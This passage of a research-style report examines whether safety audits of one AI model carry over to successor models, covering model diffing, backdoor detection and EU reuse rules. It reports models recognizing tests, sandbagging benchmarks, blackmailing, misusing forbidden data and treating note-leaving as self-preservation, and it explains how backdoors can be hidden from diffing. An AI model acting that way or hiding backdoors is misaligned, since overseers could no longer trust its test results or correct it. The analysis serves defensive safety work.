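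Using a fitted map to carry a detector over to another model doesn't avoid this problem. The prompts used to fit the map have to include ones that trigger what the detector is meant to detect, and nobody knows which prompts would activate an undiscovered deceptive circuit. The company could fit the map on role-played lies instead, but Yoo and Skapars's probe shows how much a tool built on such lies can miss.

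The successor's history is more useful. If A has no deceptive circuit, a successor that started from A's weights can have one only if later training or compression created it. The finding therefore applies most strongly to C, which was made by rounding A's weights. Rounding is unlikely to create a working circuit, so C's risk should be close to A's 0.4 percent. That figure includes the chance that A has a circuit the auditors missed, which C would probably have too.

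For F, the risk depends on what the training rewarded. If staff in the firm's customer-service conversations tell customers that a refund is impossible when it isn't, F may learn to give false answers. Reading the training data will catch some such cases but not all, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

D might have no weights in common with A. If D started from another model that already had a deceptive circuit, the audit of A would be no reason to think that training on A's answers had removed that circuit. S is in a similar position, and its risk would be close to the 2 percent that the company assumed for A before the audit. The clean audit is some evidence that the company's usual training doesn't produce deceptive models, but that evidence comes from only one model.

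The company can at least find out whether the search still works on a successor. It could make a copy of F, train a hidden behavior into the copy, and see whether auditors can find the behavior without being told what it is. If they can't, their failure to find anything in F means little. If they can, the result probably overstates their chances of finding a circuit that nobody planted, for the reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give.

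### Proofs that can be partly reused

For small networks, researchers can sometimes prove that a bad output is impossible, and they can reuse part of the proof after the network changes. The method, called branch and bound, works on networks of ReLUs, neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

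Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 2, but this bound is too loose. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and *y* is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof. In a larger network the verifier may have to split each case repeatedly, producing a tree of cases.

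Suppose fine-tuning changes the network's output *y* to 1.1 × ReLU(*x*) + 0.9 × ReLU(−*x*). A verifier starting from scratch would try the crude bound, fail, and look for a useful split. The verifier in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a tree based on the old proof and favors the kinds of split that helped before. In this example it would immediately split into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, and find that *y* is at most 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

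The verifier reuses the division into cases and recalculates the bounds. If fine-tuning had changed the first weight to 1.6, the bound for the first case would have risen to 1.6, and the verifier would have found that *x* = 1 breaks the rule. The old proof saves time, but the verifier still has to check whether the new network follows the rule. The method applies to updated networks with the same architecture, so it would work for changes like those that produced C and F but not for a successor with different layers.

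Later work reuses other parts of the computation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the network fixed and changes the question slightly, for example by letting one more input feature vary, and starts each search from the cases where the last one ended. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that an earlier search ruled out, called conflicts, so the verifier can skip them later. Reusing conflicts needs more care after fine-tuning, because a change in the weights can make a previously impossible combination possible.

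Extending this to model A would be hard, partly because of its size. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 50 of them can have up to about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations. Good bounds let a verifier skip most of these, but language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and their attention heads don't divide neatly into on and off.

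Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to state exactly what to prove. "The output never exceeds 1.5" is a precise condition on inputs and outputs, but "The model never gives a false answer in place of one it represents as true" also depends on what the model represents, and researchers have no exact definition of that. They could prove something narrower, such as that a model never outputs a certain string on a certain set of prompts. This proof would cover every prompt in the set but leave open whether the model deceives people in other ways.

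## Checking only what differs between two models

Biologists who test a substance on rats to learn what it does to people face much the same problem as the auditors. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Daniel Steel asks when a causal finding about one population holds for another that may differ from it. He calls this the problem of extrapolation.

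One answer is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they can't know of differences between populations that nobody has studied. A company makes this mistake if it assumes that findings about A hold for F because it knows of no relevant difference, when nobody has looked inside F.

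It would be better to show that the same mechanism operates in both populations, but this leads to a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers would have to study the mechanism in humans, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the rats.

### Rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from the mold on spoiled food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People who had eaten aflatoxins got liver cancer more often than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). Feeding people aflatoxins to find out would have been unethical, so researchers had to work out whether humans are more like rats or mice.

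Steel calls the researchers' solution comparative process tracing. They compared only the stages where the species were likely to differ and where a difference would affect the outcome. For aflatoxins, the obvious stage to compare was metabolism. Its first phase was similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison extremely well, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the resulting compound bound to DNA in the liver and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

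Checking a late stage can also make it unnecessary to check earlier ones. Suppose that aflatoxins can cause cancer only by damaging DNA. If the toxins damage DNA in human cells, researchers don't need to compare the earlier steps in humans and rats, because any differences don't prevent the damage.

Khosrowi argues that this method often fails in economics and public policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxins and some had cancer, so there was human evidence. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, where people hang them over their beds. In another region, people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, no existing data can show how many people would hang one up. Handing out nets there would answer the question, but it would also make the results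 from the first region unnecessary.

Khosrowi suggests asking local people what they would do with a net and testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Either check could reveal an important difference between the regions, though neither would show exactly how much the nets would reduce malaria.

### What changes when the subject is a model

A successor model is much easier to experiment on than a person, because the company can run F on any prompt, ablate any direction and then restore the original weights. The auditors can therefore do the experiment that Khosrowi's policymakers hoped to avoid.

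The audit of A is still useful for the refusal finding, because the auditors learned from it what to look for. Without that knowledge, this experiment would take much more work, so the circularity is now a matter of how much work the check requires.

The refusal direction also works as a late stage in Steel's sense. If harmful requests activate the direction in F, and ablating it stops F from refusing them, the auditors can confirm that refusal runs through one direction without tracing the earlier layers. They would need to trace those layers to learn what F's refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo and Llama models both refused through a direction but drew on different moral information, so checking a late stage isn't enough when the finding is about earlier ones.

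The absence finding is harder because Khosrowi's objection still applies. F might have a backdoor that responds only to a phrase nobody has tried. The auditors' data would not reflect that phrase's effect, just as no data from the second region reflects the effect of bed nets. The auditors can type anything into F and inspect any part of it, but they don't know which phrase to try or where to look.

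### Crosscoders and false matches

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what one has and the other lacks, so that researchers can decide where to look. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a post about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The idea comes from software, where programmers review an update by reading the lines that changed. Sun and Toneva's congruity test scores whether two models run the same algorithm, while a diff should produce a list of differences to investigate.

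The activations of two separately trained models don't correspond number by number, so an auditor can't compare the models by subtracting A's activations from S's. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once with one shared list of features. Each feature has two vectors, one in A's activation space and one in S's. When both models process the same French contract, the crosscoder might activate its features for French and for legal language. It then rebuilds A's activations from the A vectors and S's from the S vectors. Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

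If only S has a certain feature, its vector for A should have length zero. Researchers therefore measure how exclusive feature *i* is to S by

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(S)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(A)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(S)‖),

where *d*ᵢ(A) and *d*ᵢ(S) are its two vectors. A score of 1 means that the feature belongs only to S, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both.

Crosscoder training favors features that both models share. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A concept that both models have would reduce each model's error by 4, for a total of 8, and a concept found only in S would reduce S's error by 6. Training picks the shared concept, although the other matters more to S. The crosscoder then has to describe the concept found only in S with features that fit it badly. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being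 in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An auditor who checks only the features exclusive to S would miss the concept.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found this tendency when they compared a Llama and a Qwen model. Even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average score of only 0.89.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the list into features exclusive to the first model, features exclusive to the second, and shared features. For each exclusive feature, it fixes the other model's vector at zero, so the feature never has to help rebuild both models. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, but usually also gave more false positives.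 They consider the extra false positives acceptable because an auditor can check them, but not features missing from the list.

### Four models and thousands of candidates

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They tested promising features by steering.

| Model | Exclusive feature | When suppressed | When amplified |
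|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chinese Communist Party alignment | discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do | makes strongly pro-government statements |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | no notable change | asserts American superiority |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | tries to write out song lyrics, mostly inventing them | refuses to give a sandwich recipe |
| DeepSeek | Chinese Communist Party alignment | describes Tiananmen Square more truthfully | produces propaganda |

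The researchers expected the political features because of earlier research, but they did not expect the copyright feature. That feature is the best evidence that a diff can reveal something nobody was looking for.

The Llama and Qwen crosscoder was trained five times. Three runs set aside different shares of the features for each model, and two repeated the largest share with new random seeds. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A deceptive circuit might well be narrow too, so failing to find one in a single run is weak evidence that none exists.

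Each comparison also produces too many differences to examine by hand. Anthropic reports that a single comparison can yield thousands of features found in only one of the models, and that only a small fraction of these may matter for safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic descriptions to pick out the features that sounded concerning, then tested those. This method could miss a dangerous feature whose description didn't sound concerning.

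A feature exclusive to one model doesn't necessarily give it a new ability or behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may have knowledge of party alignment without having a matching direction for it. A feature that only S has could therefore be a new mechanism for something A already did. S could also connect the features it shares with A differently, which would change its behavior without adding any exclusive features.

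The method is least suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests on such a pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating the differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning and reports few false positives, and none in a test where there was no real difference. But Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly alters when existing features are active, and a search for new features could miss such a change.

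Barez and colleagues describe another way to separate what fine-tuning added from what the new text would have activated anyway. Researchers start with an autoencoder trained on A. They continue training it on A's activations for the fine-tuning data, then on F's activations for ordinary data, and finally on F's activations for the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning, because neither the new text nor the new weights produced them alone. This takes more work than a single crosscoder, but the company has the models and data it needs.

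### Backdoors that hide from a diff

Because F has the same layout as A, they can also be compared in simpler ways. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores that two models give to each possible next token. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised most. The tokens recorded most often suggest what the model learned from fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in texts about something else.

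Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 planted false beliefs about what AI training rewards and had learned to hide them. The leading tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that recipes score higher with chocolate in them. But the researchers had the list of beliefs, and an auditor without it would have to guess what the word meant. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about color words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

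Their method did better than the one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which averages the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated texts and turns the result into words. The older method got worse when the training data also contained ordinary text, as it often would in practice.

Both methods need the fine-tuning to leave a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model five backdoors. One made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string, and another made it comply with harmful requests. They also trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. The penalty pushed the words that revealed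 the backdoors far down both methods' lists.

Comparing the weights worked much better. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect's, found the directions along which the changed layers write most strongly into the residual stream, and translated those directions into words. With the best translation, one of the first ten words named the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. But they could also hide a backdoor from this method by reordering the neurons inside a layer, which, like the toy model's quarter turn, changes the weights but not what the model does. Fine-tuning only the parts that read from the residual stream also hid the backdoor. The other two methods still caught these backdoors, but no method worked against both kinds of evasion.

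Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, so their figure of 11 out of 12 isn't a detection rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so those detections reflected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. A company that compares F only with A can't detect this kind of error. If it suspected a particular trigger, it could train its own control, but it would then already know where to look.

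### A diff inside a frontier model

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains the most prominent use of model diffing on a frontier model. Anthropic compared versions of the model from different points in training, using prompts that tempt it to misbehave. Some features related to recognizing a test became more active during training, including one Anthropic labeled "Fake or suspicious content".

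Anthropic then suppressed this feature. In one test, the model had refused to use private data marked "Do Not Use", but after the suppression it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across all such experiments, the model never misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The activity of the test-recognition features also only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests was probably one of several reasons the model behaved better in them.

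This matters for any company that relies on A's successors passing the same behavioral tests. F might pass more of them because fine-tuning made it safer or because it got better at spotting tests. The scores alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the models' internals and then intervening on the differences could help. The method in this case was not the dedicated feature crosscoder, which Anthropic had not yet applied to frontier models as of March 2026.

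Comparing how two models were trained can also narrow the search. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why a version of Gemini was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They compared its training with that of the open model Olmo and traced both traits largely to the model that wrote Gemini's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. If F's training data includes answers from another model, the company should check that model's behavior as well as the answers.

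### Agents that audit fine-tuning

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated a comparison of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times.

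One attack fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only if they were in a cipher. The fine-tuned model looked fairly safe on ordinary safety tests. The agent learned the cipher from the training data and used it to ask both the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one gave instructions.

The table shows how often the agent detected an attack when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 percent of audits of harmless models.

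| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions, and a harmful-request test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of the previous row, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

When the agent questioned the two models without seeing the data, it did barely better than flagging one model in a hundred at random. The agent learned from the data which stage to compare, and Steel's method also depends on knowing this. Attacks that left little sign in the data were harder to catch, and subliminal learning was the hardest.

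The exact rates are less certain than they look because, with only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. An agent with the same tools as in the last row, except the ability to run code, scored 4.2 percent at that threshold. When Egler and colleagues allowed 5 percent false alarms, the two versions scored 59.5 and 60.1 percent, so one or two harmless models with high risk ratings probably account for most of the gap at 1 percent. Some of those ratings had a basis, since harmless training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

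When another agent reviewed ten audits that had used only the data and questions, it detected 49.4 percent of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit. Each of these audits cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120. Egler and colleagues didn't give the agent any interpretability tools, but they expect probes or model diffing to improve detection.

### What a clean diff supports

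Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless. Any diff needs some assumption of this kind, because it leaves out circuits that both models share. If the auditors missed a deceptive circuit in A and F inherited it, even a perfect diff would not show it.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. After A's clean audit, the risk that it had a deceptive circuit was about 0.43 percent, and fine-tuning had a 1 percent chance of adding one. Let *a* be the risk left after the audit, *m* the chance that fine-tuning adds a circuit, and *e* the share of added circuits that the diff detects. When all the risks are small, F's risk after a clean diff is roughly

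*a* + *m*(1 − *e*).

If the diff detects 56 percent of added circuits, F's risk falls from about 1.4 percent to 0.87 percent (0.43 + 0.44). A perfect diff would lower it to 0.43 percent, A's own risk. To reduce it further, the auditors would have to search for circuits that A might already have had.

The small chance of missing a harmful change also adds up over repeated fine-tuning. If the company fine-tunes the model ten times and gets a clean diff each time, the risk reaches about 5 percent, more than the 2 percent the company assumed before anyone audited A. Comparing each new version with A as well as with its predecessor would give the diff more chances to catch a circuit added early, although it might keep missing that circuit for the same reason.

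The formula doesn't work for S, which inherited no weights from A. S could have a deceptive circuit made entirely of features that A also has, such as one for false statements and one for what the user wants to hear. A might be harmless and use the first to correct errors and the second to choose a polite tone. A crosscoder would list both features as shared, so the diff would not reveal the deceptive circuit in S.

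## The cost of auditing each new model, and what rules allow to be reused

A company with a single successor model can audit it, but popular open models have far more successors than anyone could audit. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models shared on the website Hugging Face. Each of the four models has between one and two billion parameters.

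Han and Takahashi tested 14 models from two of the four families in detail. Among seven fine-tuned Llama models, six scored between 1 and 14 points lower on safety tests than Meta's own chat version, and one scored 6 points higher. Repeating safety training on every derivative is often infeasible, so they computed one safety direction in the original chat model and added it to each derivative as a small change to the weights. In the Llama family, this raised safety scores by an average of 8.5 points, more than the average loss of 4.9 points. A direction from A may therefore help strengthen refusals in many fine-tuned copies of A. But applying the direction to every copy doesn't reveal which ones had lost their refusals, or what else had changed.

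### What an audit of a frontier model takes

The large developers have fewer models to check, but they release them quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on its tests before release, is dated May 28. By November 9, when the company published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had released seven models in all, or about one every four weeks. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so each pair counts once.)

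There seems to be no public figure for how much staff time or computing it takes to audit a frontier model's internals. Some of both goes into building tools for the particular model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, describes a sparse autoencoder that the company trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. For each model, auditors also have to build a separate version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, which turns activations into sentences.

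Staff time is limited too. According to *Section 4a*, another outside summary, Mythos Preview had to go through a new 24-hour period of alignment testing, involving interpretability staff, before Anthropic's employees could use it as an agent. The website All Things How reports that Anthropic once gave Mythos Preview a draft alignment assessment to review, and that one of the model's comments was that the assessment had been put together under time pressure.

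Anthropic mostly repeats its search on each new model instead of assuming that the old results still hold. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that read transcripts flagged by other monitoring. The investigator used the sentences that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool produces to look for things the model represented internally but didn't say. Anthropic had done the same for Mythos 5 in June, and did it again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

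Some findings appeared in both July and September. Both models represented a hidden grader that nobody had mentioned, registered that they were making facts up, and represented the user as having approved an action when the user hadn't. Other findings appeared in only one list. For example, Opus 5 represented leaving notes for its future sessions as a form of self-preservation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the September findings as consistent with earlier models, but Anthropic had to repeat the examination to learn this.

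Even these repeated audits involve some reuse. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the investigator examined activations from an early snapshot of the model, which Anthropic trained further before release. The released model is therefore a successor of the one examined, much as F is a successor of A. Anthropic doesn't report checking whether the findings still held for the final version. It may have had little choice, because rebuilding a tool for a new snapshot takes time.

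The amount of internal analysis also varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has about 20 pages of it, plus a section on suppressing the model's representations of being tested. The reports on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each have about four pages of internal analysis and no section on that experiment. Page counts are a crude measure, but lower capability can't explain the shorter treatment, since Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5. The experiment would have been worth repeating because its effect may differ between models. All Things How describes an earlier Anthropic model in which suppressing these representations increased deceptive behavior more than it had in previous models.

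Auditing tools also change between releases. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (diagrams of which features led to an output) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). If a finding disappears between two releases, the reason may be a change in the tools rather than in the model.

Some of Anthropic's conclusions do rest on comparing a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and in those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, that the new model was no more capable overall than the best one it already had. For such models it may leave out the most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, because they are unlikely to change the result. It judged Opus 5's alignment risk very low partly because it had judged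 Fable 5's very low and had found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models together, argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. Millikan would recognize this as reasoning from a shared history. The report combines this argument with evidence about how Anthropic trained the newer models and how they did in their own assessments.

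### When reuse pays

Suppose a full audit costs *C* and a quick comparison with A costs *k*. After the comparison, the company sends a share *f* of successors on to a full audit and accepts the rest. Sometimes it will accept a harmful successor that a full audit would have caught. If *p* is the chance of this for each successor, and *L* is the loss when it happens, reuse pays when

*k* + *fC* + *pL* < *C*.

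Duan's experiments give a rough value for *f*. About 45 percent of the tests of frozen probes on fine-tuned models showed a large drop. With *C* = 100, *k* = 10 and *f* = 0.45, the left side is 10 + 45 + *pL*, so reuse is worthwhile only if *pL* is below 45. On quantized models, only about 2 percent of the tests showed a large drop. With *f* = 0.02, the limit rises to 88, which makes reuse much more attractive for C than for F. These values of *f* are probably too high, because a company can often repair or retrain a stale probe for far less than a full audit costs.

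The total cost is still high with reuse. With *f* = 0.45, checking 2,700 derivatives would cost 2,700 × 55 = 148,500, as much as 1,485 full audits.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier example, F's risk of having a deceptive circuit was about 0.9 percent after a clean diff and 0.7 percent after a second clean audit, so relying on the diff adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk for each successor accepted that way. The company accepts 55 percent of successors on the diff, which makes *p* about 0.001. Reuse is then worthwhile as long as *L* is below 45,000, or 450 times the cost of a full audit.

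Suppose a full audit costs $1 million. If a deceptive customer-service model could cause at most $10 million in refunds and lawsuits, the expected loss from reuse is $10,000 per successor, and the company saves $450,000. If the model could instead help cause a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, more than 20 times the saving. In that case, even the 0.7 percent risk that remains after a full audit has an expected cost of $70 million, so the company should ask whether to release the model at all.

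Nobody knows *p* well enough to apply the rule with confidence when *L* is large. The value of *p* depends on how often successors acquire a dangerous mechanism and how often the comparison misses it. Even if a company's comparison caught the planted behavior in all 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, its true miss rate could be about 5 percent, and it could be higher for mechanisms that nobody planted.

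The company that saves money on audits may also not bear the loss. If most of the $10 billion loss falls on other people, a company that counts only its own costs will reuse findings too often. This is one reason for governments to set rules about reuse.

### The European shortcut

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can follow the Code to meet these duties or show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026. The relevant text is in the Code's safety rules, which the Institute has copied online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

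The Code allows a company to do less for a new model if it resembles an older one that counts as safe. The comparison is made separately for each risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. An older model can be a "safe reference model" for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
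- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities. The company may disregard negligible differences, and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
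- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company also has to leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know about the reference model and for errors in measurement.

A company whose new model qualifies doesn't have to have independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. It still has to run its own evaluations. The exemption can save a lot of time, because 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations under the Code, and Anthropic's releases are about that far apart.

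If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. The Code doesn't require the company to withdraw the newer model during those six months unless that model's own risks turn out to be unacceptable. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company could release six more models in that time.

Doubts about an older model can arise quickly. Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5. Less than six weeks later, it reported that it had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after that report, keeps the new rating. A low risk can still be acceptable, so this change wouldn't by itself disqualify a reference model under the Code. But if a company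 has judged five models against one reference model, a serious doubt about the reference extends to the other five.

The Code is also unclear about whether a model that used the exemption can become a reference. If it can, a company could compare each model only with the one before it, and a series of minor increases could add up to a large one. Comparing every new model with the original reference would prevent this.

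### Should the rule require the same mechanism?

None of the conditions concerns how the new model produces its behavior. Suppose S scores no higher than A on the benchmarks, and the company can think of no new way for S to cause harm and knows of no worrying difference. S would qualify even if A refuses through a direction for harmfulness and S refuses by detecting words such as "bomb". The Code doesn't require the company to look for these word detectors, but if the company knew about them and could foresee that they made S easier to misuse, it would have to take that into account.

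There is a good case for leaving mechanisms out of the rules. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on what it knows and can do, and a model that can't solve the relevant problems is little help however it works inside. A law that required two models to share a mechanism would also need a test for whether they do. Researchers don't have one reliable enough to settle a dispute, since Méloux and colleagues and Mahale found conflicting explanations for single networks. Requiring outside evaluation for every small update would also take up scarce experts' time with models that are probably harmless.

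The case is weakest on loss of control, because that risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and the benchmarks in the second condition measure only abilities. A model that deliberately does badly on them looks safer than the reference because its scores are lower. The Code tells companies to minimize this kind of deception when they run the benchmarks, but the exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention suggests that outputs alone may not reveal it.

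Tendencies matter only under the third condition, which covers *known* differences. This favors a company that has never looked inside S, as Trott's objection to extrapolating by default implies. The safety margin should offset some of that advantage.

When two models do equally well on a behavioral test, the result may also be weaker evidence of how the newer one behaves in real use, because it may be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to tell its test scenarios from records of real use. Opus 5 was right 95 percent of the time, Opus 4.8 86 percent and Opus 4.7 72 percent. The institute warned that a model might act on what it recognizes without mentioning it, so good behavior in its tests might not carry over to real use.

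I think the shortcut is reasonable for risks that depend mainly on a model's abilities, but it should be narrower for loss of control. The rule could require a fresh search of the new model's internals with whatever tools exist, but not proof that the mechanisms match. Anthropic does something like this voluntarily, and under the Code, evaluators should already get access to activations where appropriate.

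### What sets off a new assessment

The Code also lists reasons to reassess a model that is already on sale. They include:

- further training, new software tools or more computing power per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do,
- a material change in how people use it,
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one,
- new evidence that the old evaluations were unreliable, or much better ways of doing them.

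If the company plans the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it generally has to update its report every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

Under these rules, F needs a new assessment if the customer-service training materially changed its abilities or tendencies. The rules don't list a change of mechanism that leaves behavior the same as a reason for a new assessment, but a company could add it. The Code requires each report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. If that argument relies on the alarm that reads *r*, the company could include "the probe's false-alarm rate rises above 1 percent" or "ablating *r* no longer stops refusals." With either condition, the company would have to keep checking an interpretability finding. A much better tool for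 finding deceptive circuits could also trigger a reassessment, because it would be a better way of evaluating the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so whether a modified model needs a new report depends largely on the company's own definition. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the European Code.

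Under its own safety policy, Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and states in it whether the new model changes its latest overall risk assessment. It publishes the overall assessment separately, and not for every model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment risk section for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", a list of changes since the last assessment. Such an update is easier to write and read, but it relies on the earlier conclusions without rechecking them.

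Most of the 2,700 derivatives that Han and Takahashi counted fall outside these rules. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and the experts who drafted it assumed there would be 5 to 15. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than it takes to train a model with one or two billion parameters. Whoever downloads one of these derivatives has to decide what to check, often without knowing how its maker trained it.
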